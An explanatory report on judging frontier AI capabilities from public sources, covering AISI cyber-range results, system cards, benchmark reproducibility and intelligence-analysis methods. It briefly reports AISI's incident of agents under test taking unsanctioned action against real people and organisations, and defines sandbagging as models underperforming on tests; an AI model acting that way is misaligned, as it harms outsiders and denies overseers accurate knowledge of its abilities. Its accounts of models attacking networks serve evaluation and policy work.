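# Using public research and evaluation reports as evidence of frontier AI capabilities

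## What counts as public evidence of AI capabilities?

Public evidence of AI capabilities is the published material that people outside AI companies use to judge what AI systems can do and how someone could misuse them. It includes developers' announcements and safety reports, tests by governments and private firms, academic papers, tables of test scores, and incident reports. Legislators, security staff, journalists and most researchers have little other evidence, because a handful of companies build the strongest models and hold the fullest information about them.

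### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one in late 2026. Companies often use a new model internally before they announce or release it, and during that time it is an *undisclosed model*. The *public frontier*, the most capable model that outsiders can use at a given date, may therefore be less capable than the best model in existence.

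A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do or what its developer allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, which it describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In these exercises, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and a program checks whether it has.

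A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives SWE-bench as one example in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its account of current practice. SWE-bench consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model's score is the share it fixes. If the test questions or answers were in the model's training data (*contamination*), a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

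Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Part of that effort goes into the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the testers capped one set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task to keep results comparable over time. In a different experiment, they allowed up to 100 million and thought recent models would do even better with more.

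*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. A chatbot that refuses to write ransomware may still be able to write it. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with only the other resources they would have. To measure it, researchers might ask novices to work through a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory procedure. If 30% succeed with internet search alone and 45% with both internet search and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

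Developers publish much of this information in a *system card*, a report released with a model that describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. (Some developers call it a model card or model report.) For example, OpenAI states in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

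### Who writes the public record

The people who know most about a model are usually also the people with most at stake in how it looks.

| Kind of source | Who writes it | Usual access | What the writer gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release announcement | The developer | Complete, including unpublished results | Customers, investors, recruits |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with outside testers' findings | Complete | Trust, and a record of having tested |
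| Third-party or government evaluation | Private firms, non-profits, state institutes | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes before release | Reputation and further access; for governments, early warning |
| Academic paper | Mostly university researchers | Released models, or models whose weights anyone can download | Publications and citations |
| Benchmark database | Non-profits, companies, research coalitions | Other people's scores, plus their own runs on released models | Standing as a reference |
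| Incident or threat report | Developers, evaluators, victims | Their own logs and investigations | A warning to others, and the first say on what happened |
| Synthesis | Expert panels, governments | The published record, plus reviewers' comments | Influence on policy |

A developer may have reason to make its model look strong in one chapter of a system card and harmless in another, because a high coding score sells subscriptions, while a high score for helping novices with biological weapons brings extra safeguards, delay and political attention. The contents of system cards also vary. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI's cards cover tests before and after release and include work by outside evaluators, whereas most of Meta's 22 cards explain systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. Cards about ranking posts provide little evidence of frontier capabilities.

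Outside evaluators are more independent than developers, but they have to negotiate for access. AISI lists what it needs for a good test: a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual training to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, talks with the developer's own testers, and enough time before launch. It also considers the science too immature for such tests to certify that a system is safe. Private evaluators work under similar constraints. Irregular, a security-testing firm that worked with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing suggests that the relationship affected those results, but a firm that relies on developers for future access is less independent than a university group testing a product that any customer can buy.

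Governments have their own reasons to publish. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency, public understanding and trust as its aims. A state institute presumably also benefits from showing that its work is worth the money.

Databases collect scores reported by developers and others, and details get lost in the process. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and recorded whether the developer or someone else had reported each one. One of its examples is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The paper traces this score to the accuracy figure for one version of the benchmark, MATH-500, in a collection by the firm Artificial Analysis. Without that information, a reader could easily compare the score with one from a different version.

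Incident reports are valuable because they cover what models did outside the plan of a test, but the party whose conduct is in question often writes them. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse by their own customers, draw on usage records that nobody else can inspect.

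Syntheses inherit the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence they summarise. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel. Its reference list marks with an asterisk each work that comes from a for-profit AI company or mostly from such a company's staff, so readers can see where the evidence relies on industry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is narrower and closer to the source, since it summarises two years of the institute's own tests.

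### From a score to a judgement

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must attack. The model started on a separate machine with network access but no login credentials. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. The designers had not planted a route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

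The score, then, is 12 out of 12. Anyone who concludes from it that the best AI systems can now break into well-defended companies also relies on five further claims:

1. The report is accurate.
2. The tested configuration shows what the model can do.
3. The model represents the frontier.
4. The reports that exist represent the tests that evaluators ran.
5. The capability would matter in real misuse.

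Public evidence can be inaccurate because of errors in the testing, the write-up or the retelling. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in just over five hours, while Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours. Both figures may be right if the shorter time is from a single fast run, but they give quite different impressions of the model's speed. Mathur also describes Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI used those words for The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range that it contrasted with Zero Energy.

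AISI tested each model in a particular configuration, with a harness, a budget, a starting position and disabled safeguards. The starting position was wrong because a fault in the range's router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones, as Help Net Security explains. On the other hand, AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post quotes it as wanting readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair for the task the models faced, but there is no score yet for the harder task AISI meant to set, which starts outside the network.

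A success is stronger evidence that a model can do a task than a failure is that it can't. Twelve successes prove that the model can do the task under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less about that model, since stronger elicitation might have turned some of them into successes.

*Frontier.* At the time of publication, AISI had Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models. A rival's model or an undisclosed one might do better. A model's name also does not fully identify the version tested. After publishing its first assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of the same Anthropic model. AISI reported that this checkpoint completed a range that no model had solved before.

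AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs, and disclosed that an infrastructure fault had cut short a twelfth. Most omissions are harder to spot. AISI built a series of harder ranges after April 2026, and a perfect score on one does not show how the model did on the others, let alone what other evaluators found but did not publish. AISI limits its own discretion over what to report by approving the methods and a draft of the report before it gets a model to test. This rule does not apply to the developers and firms that decide separately what to publish.

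The fifth claim, about real misuse, may well hold for a neglected network and fail for a closely watched one. The simulated company had automated protection software but no staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the network used no cloud identity services, which AISI itself calls unusual today. An actual attacker would also have to get round the safeguards that AISI had disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence authority, that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security reports him saying that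 the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own.

Misusing a measured capability takes more work in biology. LAB-Bench, another of the Frontier Model Forum's examples, measures how well a model handles practical biology research tasks. A person who wanted to misuse that ability would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

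A reader who gave each of the five claims a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together a chance of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% is the chance that at least one claim is false, which is different from the chance that AI is weaker than the score suggests. A published result can understate or overstate the situation depending on which claim is false. For example, if the third claim fails, a stronger model exists somewhere, and if the fifth fails, the danger is smaller than it looks.

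### Random error and selection bias

Random error is scatter from chance, which more data reduces. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were independent and that its true success rate was *p*. The chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is *p*¹², which drops below 5% once *p* is under about 0.78. Twelve successes in 12 runs therefore make a true rate below 78% implausible, and 120 in 120 would raise that bound to about 97.5%. But more runs would not remove the error from the faulty router, which would have been present in all 120. An error like this, which pushes every result the same way, is called a bias.

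*Selection bias* arises when published results differ systematically from what is true of all models or all tests. Random error alone can produce it. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 60, and scores vary between runs in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer runs the benchmark ten times and announces the best result. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the announced score will tend to be around 64.6, even though every run was honest. Collecting a hundred such announcements would only make a reader more confident in the wrong number, because their average would also be near 64.6.

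Choosing the best run, contamination, and accidental help like that from the router all make a model look stronger than it is. Models look weaker than they are when the computing budget is small, the scorer counts a refusal as an inability, a study covers only older released models, or a developer keeps an alarming result private. Models may also perform below their ability during a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

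One report can contain both biases that overstate capabilities and biases that understate them, as the Zero Energy results do, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The direction of the bias can also change with the question. The absence of human defenders didn't exaggerate what the Astra models achieved inside the simulation, but it could badly exaggerate their chances against a company with staff monitoring its network at night. Which error is more harmful also depends on the decision. Scores that are too high are worse for a firm choosing a coding assistant, while scores that are too low are worse for a government deciding how urgently hospitals should repair their networks.

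## How do security analysts work from open sources?

*Open-source intelligence* (OSINT) is the systematic collection, checking and analysis of publicly available information to answer a security question. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Intelligence agencies, war-crimes investigators, journalists and corporate security teams all use OSINT. Like anyone who reads AI evaluations, they have to deal with missing information, sources that have something to gain, and single claims that can appear in many places.

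Two public standards describe much of the routine security analysts use. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and binds the American intelligence agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the first version dates from 2007, and the Director approved the standards again in June 2023. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) comes from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers online evidence of war crimes and human rights violations, which may have to meet a court's standards. Judging AI capabilities is more like the work of American intelligence analysts, who usually have to help someone decide before the evidence is complete, but the Protocol is more useful on how to handle web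 pages.

### Framing the question and collecting material

"How dangerous is AI at hacking?" is too broad a question to answer by reading, so an analyst would narrow it to something like "Can a criminal group with no expert hackers use a model that is on sale today to break into a typical hospital network?" This version specifies the model, the attacker, the target and the date, and changing any of them changes which evidence matters. For example, if the attacker is a state that might steal an undisclosed model, scores for released models are not enough. The analyst also needs a deadline for answering, because ODNI expects analysis to arrive while the reader can still act on it.

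The overview *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Readers of AI reports most often skip preservation. An investigator saves a copy of each page with its address and the time of capture, and computes a *hash*, a short code that would differ if anyone altered the file. If a developer corrects a system card after release, someone who saved only the link can't show the original score.

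Analysts can also introduce selection bias when they collect sources. A search for "AI model hacks company network" returns reports of successes. To find failures, analysts need to run other searches, such as for the names of benchmarks on which models still do badly. They also need to record the searches that returned nothing, because otherwise a gap in their notes could mean either that no evidence exists or that nobody looked for it.

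### Grading the source and the claim separately

British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty scale* during the Second World War, and many military and police forces still use it in some form. It gives each piece of information a letter for the source and a number for the claim.

| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
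| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a source's record doesn't guarantee that a particular claim is true or false. A result from an evaluator with an excellent record would be graded A4 if it conflicted with everyone else's. A leaked table of scores posted by an anonymous account is F6 until someone learns more about it. F and 6 mean only that the analyst doesn't know, though they are easy to misread as the worst grades.

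A letter grade for reliability should apply to a source on a particular subject. A developer may earn a B for reporting how many tasks its model completed and a D for comparing that model with a competitor's. ODNI lists factors that affect a source's quality, including access, expertise, motivation, possible bias, the age of its information and the chance of deliberate deception. Developers rate very well on access and badly on motivation, while the reverse is often true of a university group testing a released product. Both might get a B, so a sentence explaining the grade is more useful than the letter alone.

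The scale has other weaknesses. "Usually reliable" might mean right 70% of the time to one analyst and 90% to another. Analysts also tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or B2, because they believe a claim when they trust its source, so the number often adds no information to the letter.

### Tracing claims to their origin

An analyst can't justify giving a claim a credibility rating of 1 without knowing whether its sources are independent. *Circular reporting* occurs when one claim reaches an analyst through several channels and so appears to be confirmed.

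The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual review on 3 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that the agency considers it "highly likely" that ransomware gangs will use AI-powered malware against the country's essential services by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reported the same judgement, so the two articles provide only one agency's assessment. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, covers a different but related judgement about attacks on outdated technology, which also comes from the NCSC, in a speech by its chief.

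Details also change as news outlets repeat an assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's first sentence describes AI-powered malware as "strongly expected" to feature in such attacks, and the NCSC's own term, "highly likely", appears only further down. The NCSC defines a numerical range for "highly likely" but not for "strongly expected", so another outlet that copied only the opening sentence would lose that range.

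An analyst traces a claim by following references back to the person who ran the test, saw the event or made the judgement. If there are no references, identical wording or an identical mistake in two articles suggests a common origin. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* makes tracing easier for readers of American intelligence reports by requiring a numbered endnote wherever a report cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. ODNI has since issued a separate standard for publicly available material, as GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes.

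Official bodies can repeat each other too. AISI says it works with organisations like the NCSC, which then publish advice to businesses. In December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI's tests were very likely part of his evidence, since he commented publicly on the Zero Energy results at the time. His post therefore adds the NCSC's knowledge of real networks, but it isn't a second measurement of what the models can do.

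Sources can be only partly independent. Two laboratories may run separate tests on the same flawed benchmark, or attack the same simulated network containing a faulty router, and get the same wrong answer. Analysts therefore have to check what two sources share as well as whether one copied the other.

### Testing rival hypotheses

ODNI requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. A well-known method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks for evidence that counts against an explanation rather than for it.

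Suppose a new model scores 80% on a programming benchmark where its predecessor scored 60%. The new model may be better at programming, the answers may have been in its training data, or the developer may have given it a better harness.

| Evidence | Better programmer | Contamination | Better harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The score rose from 60% to 80% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The new model has a similar lead on problems written after its training ended | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
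| The old model scores only 62% with the new harness | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

The less prominent findings in the other rows help an analyst choose between the explanations. The rise in the score would be the headline, but it doesn't help, because all of the explanations predict it.

Such a table can look more rigorous than it is. It leaves out any explanation that nobody listed, and two explanations may each be partly right. It also depends on assumptions, for example that the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. When an argument depends on an assumption, ODNI wants analysts to state it explicitly and explain what would follow if it were wrong. ODNI also wants them to name *indicators*, which are future observations that would change the judgement. For the programming score, one indicator would be the new model's lead shrinking when another group writes the problems.

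### Stating probability and confidence

Writers on AI risk often use "could" and "may", partly because no outcome can prove such claims wrong. Intelligence agencies instead assign percentage ranges to their terms for likelihood. The American ranges below come from ODNI's directive, and the British ones from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's "probability yardstick", which the NCSC uses.

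| US term | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

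The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, presumably to discourage arguments over whether something is 54% or 56% likely. Readers need the definitions because many people would take a "realistic possibility" to be a fairly small chance, but on this scale it is close to even.

*Confidence* describes how good the basis for a judgement is, which is different from the judgement's probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two rival models might also give each a 50% chance of being better at hacking, but with low confidence, because one good test could change that estimate a lot. NIU, the US intelligence agencies' own university, found that confidence levels depend mainly on the quality of the sources. Some analysts also consider how many assumptions they have made, how hard the question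 is and whether someone might be deceiving them. NIU also found that senior readers were confused by sentences that contained both a probability and a confidence level, and ODNI's directive forbids combining them in this way.

ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to lower their risk of being wrong. A summary of AI evaluations that ends with "more research is needed" may be accurate and still fail this standard if its reader must make a decision soon.

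### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts that in early 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, visited the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. Papers on nuclear fission, including those by the field's leading researchers, had disappeared from the American and British journals. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because it had military value, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb.

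Flyorov was right that the silence on fission was deliberate. American physicists had organised a voluntary system for withholding such papers in 1940, and by 1942 both countries were working towards a weapon. His reasoning also holds up fairly well against other explanations. Physicists leaving for other war work such as radar, journals going missing in the post, or a shortage of interesting questions would not account very well for the sudden halt, because fission had filled the journals in 1939 and they were still printing other work. Flyorov also had the expertise to know which papers should have been there.

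He couldn't learn from the missing papers how large the foreign programmes were, how far they had got or whether a bomb would work. American physicists began withholding papers well before the Manhattan Project existed, at first more because they worried about Germany than because they had a large programme of their own. It is hard to say how much his letter achieved, because Stalin's government also had information from British documents on the feasibility of a bomb, which Soviet spies had obtained in 1941.

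Hindsight makes the method look better than it is. People remember Flyorov because he was right, and nobody has compiled a list of the times scientists stopped publishing and it meant nothing. An AI company that stops publishing on a technique may have made a breakthrough, want to protect a product or have given up on the idea. Analysts should weigh the silence according to how often each of these leads to silence. That calculation belongs with the methods for combining incomplete reports.

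### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state would be next to build a bomb. The laboratory wanted to find out how much a country without nuclear weapons could learn from published material. It recruited physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapon design. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They had to produce a credible design for a nuclear explosive without access to secret information. According to the laboratory's 1967 summary report, now partly declassified, they succeeded with about three person-years of work over two and a half years.

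This one success shows that the task was possible, and it is strong evidence that secrecy protected the design less well than many had assumed. Officials could keep individual facts classified, but capable people could use open physics and engineering to work out much of what was missing.

The Nth Country Experiment doesn't show that the physicists could have built a weapon. They didn't have to obtain the nuclear material, manufacture anything or avoid discovery, and those steps have stopped or slowed real programmes. Livermore had also chosen them, so they weren't typical members of the public, and a country with few trained physicists might have done much worse.

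The team also had help that it could not have found in a library, because laboratory staff gave it plausible results for experiments it described in writing. The team could not check its finished design either, so people with secret knowledge did, and they judged it credible. Public sources were enough to produce a design but not to confirm that it was right. An outsider who concludes from published research that a certain misuse of AI would work is in a similar position. The safest way to check may require privileged access, and actually attempting the misuse would be dangerous or illegal.

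### Open sources in AI rules and threat assessments

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already mentions OSINT. Its safety chapter covers the general-purpose models that could cause harm on the largest scale. Under Measure 3.1, companies that sign the Code have to gather "model-independent information" about each risk, meaning information that doesn't come from testing the model itself. Examples include web searches that use OSINT methods, literature reviews, market analyses of what other models can do, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. Companies can choose among these methods, and the effort should suit the risk.

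Measure 3.2 also requires evaluations of the model itself, which have to be designed using the information from Measure 3.1. For example, if the literature shows that novices usually fail at one step of a laboratory procedure, testers can check whether the model helps with that step. Under the Code, then, even a company with complete access to its own model needs both open sources and tests. Outsiders can do everything that Measure 3.1 lists except review private training data, but for Measure 3.2 they need models that they can buy, download or get permission to test.

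Outsiders can still reach useful conclusions. The Code sets a standard for a company deciding whether to put a powerful model on the market, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its old servers this year needs much less evidence.

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, combines open sources with secret ones. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. Its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC says the last two draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 edition, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

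The public therefore gets the agency's judgements without the evidence for each one. In 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research their victims, find security flaws and write basic malware. That judgement might rest on intercepted messages, on incidents that victims reported, or on threat reports that AI companies had published. If it rests mainly on the companies' reports, citing the NCSC to confirm those reports would be circular reporting, and an outsider has no way to find out whether it does. The agency deserves a high grade as a source, but a claim that readers can't trace to its evidence should rarely get a 1.

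Secret sources also seem to have given the NCSC only limited help in predicting what AI models would do. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. AISI's Zero Energy results of December 2026 weaken that judgement but don't refute it, because the NCSC was writing about real-world attacks and "unlikely" on the British scale still allows a chance of up to 35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. AISI had to revise its own figures too, despite its early access to models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on substantially exceeded both trends.

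The NCSC has a clearer advantage in what it knows about attackers and victims. According to Constantin, it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of the incidents as nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods such as exploiting known flaws, using stolen passwords and tricking employees. The agency also judged it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure. Benchmarks don't measure intentions, and victims have good reasons not to publicise incidents. This kind of information may be more useful than another test score for judging whether a capability matters in real misuse.

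### A worked example: three reports, two sources

Suppose a developer announces that its new model completes 70% of the tasks on the company's private hacking benchmark, up from 40% for the previous model. The next morning, a newspaper repeats the figures under the headline "New AI can hack most company networks". Six weeks later, a university group with ordinary paid access to both models tests them on 50 tasks of its own. The new model completes 29 (58%) and the old one 18 (36%). An analyst wants to know whether the new model is better at hacking tasks than the old one.

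| Report | Grade on arrival | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's announcement | B3 | Full access and a good record, but a motive to impress and no outside check yet |
| Newspaper, repeating the figures | No separate grade | The reporter read the announcement and tested nothing |
| Newspaper, on "most company networks" | C5 | A fairly reliable newspaper, but the announcement does not support the claim |
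| University retest | B2 | Competent testers with their own tasks and no stake in the sale, but a small sample |

The newspaper's repetition gets no grade of its own because the article would have appeared whether or not the figures were right. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the model has improved. Companies like to announce progress, so the analyst considers the announcement only twice as likely if the improvement is real as if it isn't. The retest result is six times as likely if the improvement is real. Multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The article is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds.

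An analyst who mistakenly counted the article as another announcement would double the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%. That error is small, but most announcements get more than one article. Counting ten articles this way would raise the odds above 12,000 to 1, even though nobody had run another test.

The retest also raises the grade of the developer's claim that the new model is better than the old one from 3 to 1, because an independent group found the same thing with different tasks. The 70% figure stays at 3 because nobody outside the company has run its private benchmark. If the university had used the developer's tasks or harness, the retest would deserve less weight, since both results could share a flaw. The newspaper would become a third source if its reporter had tested the models or obtained internal results that the company had not announced.

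In ODNI's terms, the analyst could write: "It is very likely that the new model is better than its predecessor at this kind of hacking task. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because it rests on one company's announcement and one small independent test." Neither source tested the models against a defended company network, so the newspaper's headline remains at C5.

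## Are the scores that developers publish accurate and representative?

A published score can be wrong, or it can be accurate but unrepresentative of the other scores the developer obtained. Outsiders can check a score's accuracy by running the same test themselves, but this does little to show whether the score is representative. If a developer tests its model on twenty benchmarks and announces the best five, someone who reruns those five may confirm every number without learning how the model scored on the other fifteen.

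### Can outsiders reproduce the scores?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested. Most of the developers' scores came from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not reported a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

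| Model | Developer's score (%) | Independent score (%) | Standard error | Difference | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
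| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column shows the result of a *z-test*. The result, *z*, is each difference divided by the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the independent score. For GPT-5, *z* is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. Epoch AI counted a difference as significant if *z* fell outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if only chance separated the two scores. None of the eight models came close to that threshold. Epoch AI concluded that most developers report accurately and that systematic overestimation is rare.

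The test could easily have missed a small exaggeration, though. A difference would need to be about 4 points for Grok 4, and more than 6 for Opus 4.1, to be statistically significant. Looking at all the models together helps a little. Six of the eight developers' scores are higher than the independent ones, and the average difference is 0.7 points, or 1.1 without Mistral, whose figure came from someone else. If the errors are independent, each average has a standard error of about 1 point. The results are therefore consistent with no exaggeration, but also with an average exaggeration of 2 or 3 points.

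The standard errors are probably also too large for this comparison. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which should reduce the random variation between runs to less than a point. Most of the remaining error reflects the chance that a different set of 198 questions would have been easier or harder. But the developers used the same questions, so that error largely cancels out in the difference between the two scores. The table supports this: if the standard errors were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of all eight *z* values falling between −1 and 1. Comparing the answers question by question could reveal smaller differences, perhaps including the 2.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

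The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, and at least one gap outside it is much larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows how much these choices vary even for a simple multiple-choice test, since public versions of GPQA word the question differently, and some have a default temperature of 0.5 while another uses 1.0. Even so, Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores matched independent runs.

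Evidence from other benchmarks is thinner and less reassuring. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a 2023 case involving MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Google's Gemini paper reported a score of 71.8%, but outside researchers got 65.22%, even though both gave the model five worked examples first. Reuel and colleagues found results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that test. Only 18 of these models had a score from the developer, and 12 of the 18 also had one from an outsider. For six models, scores from different sources differed by more than the study's threshold. About 98% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

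A developer's score on a well-known benchmark usually seems accurate to within a few points, though the gap is occasionally larger when the test settings differ. That is enough to show that GPT-5 is better at GPQA Diamond than Mistral Large 2407, which scores more than 30 points lower, but not to rank GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose developers' scores are within 2 points of each other.

### Which scores do developers announce?

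*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

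Someone comparing two new models may therefore find few benchmarks with scores for both. Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it as one, and others used it as evidence of reasoning. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. They also kept using benchmarks after others had found faults in them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that report.

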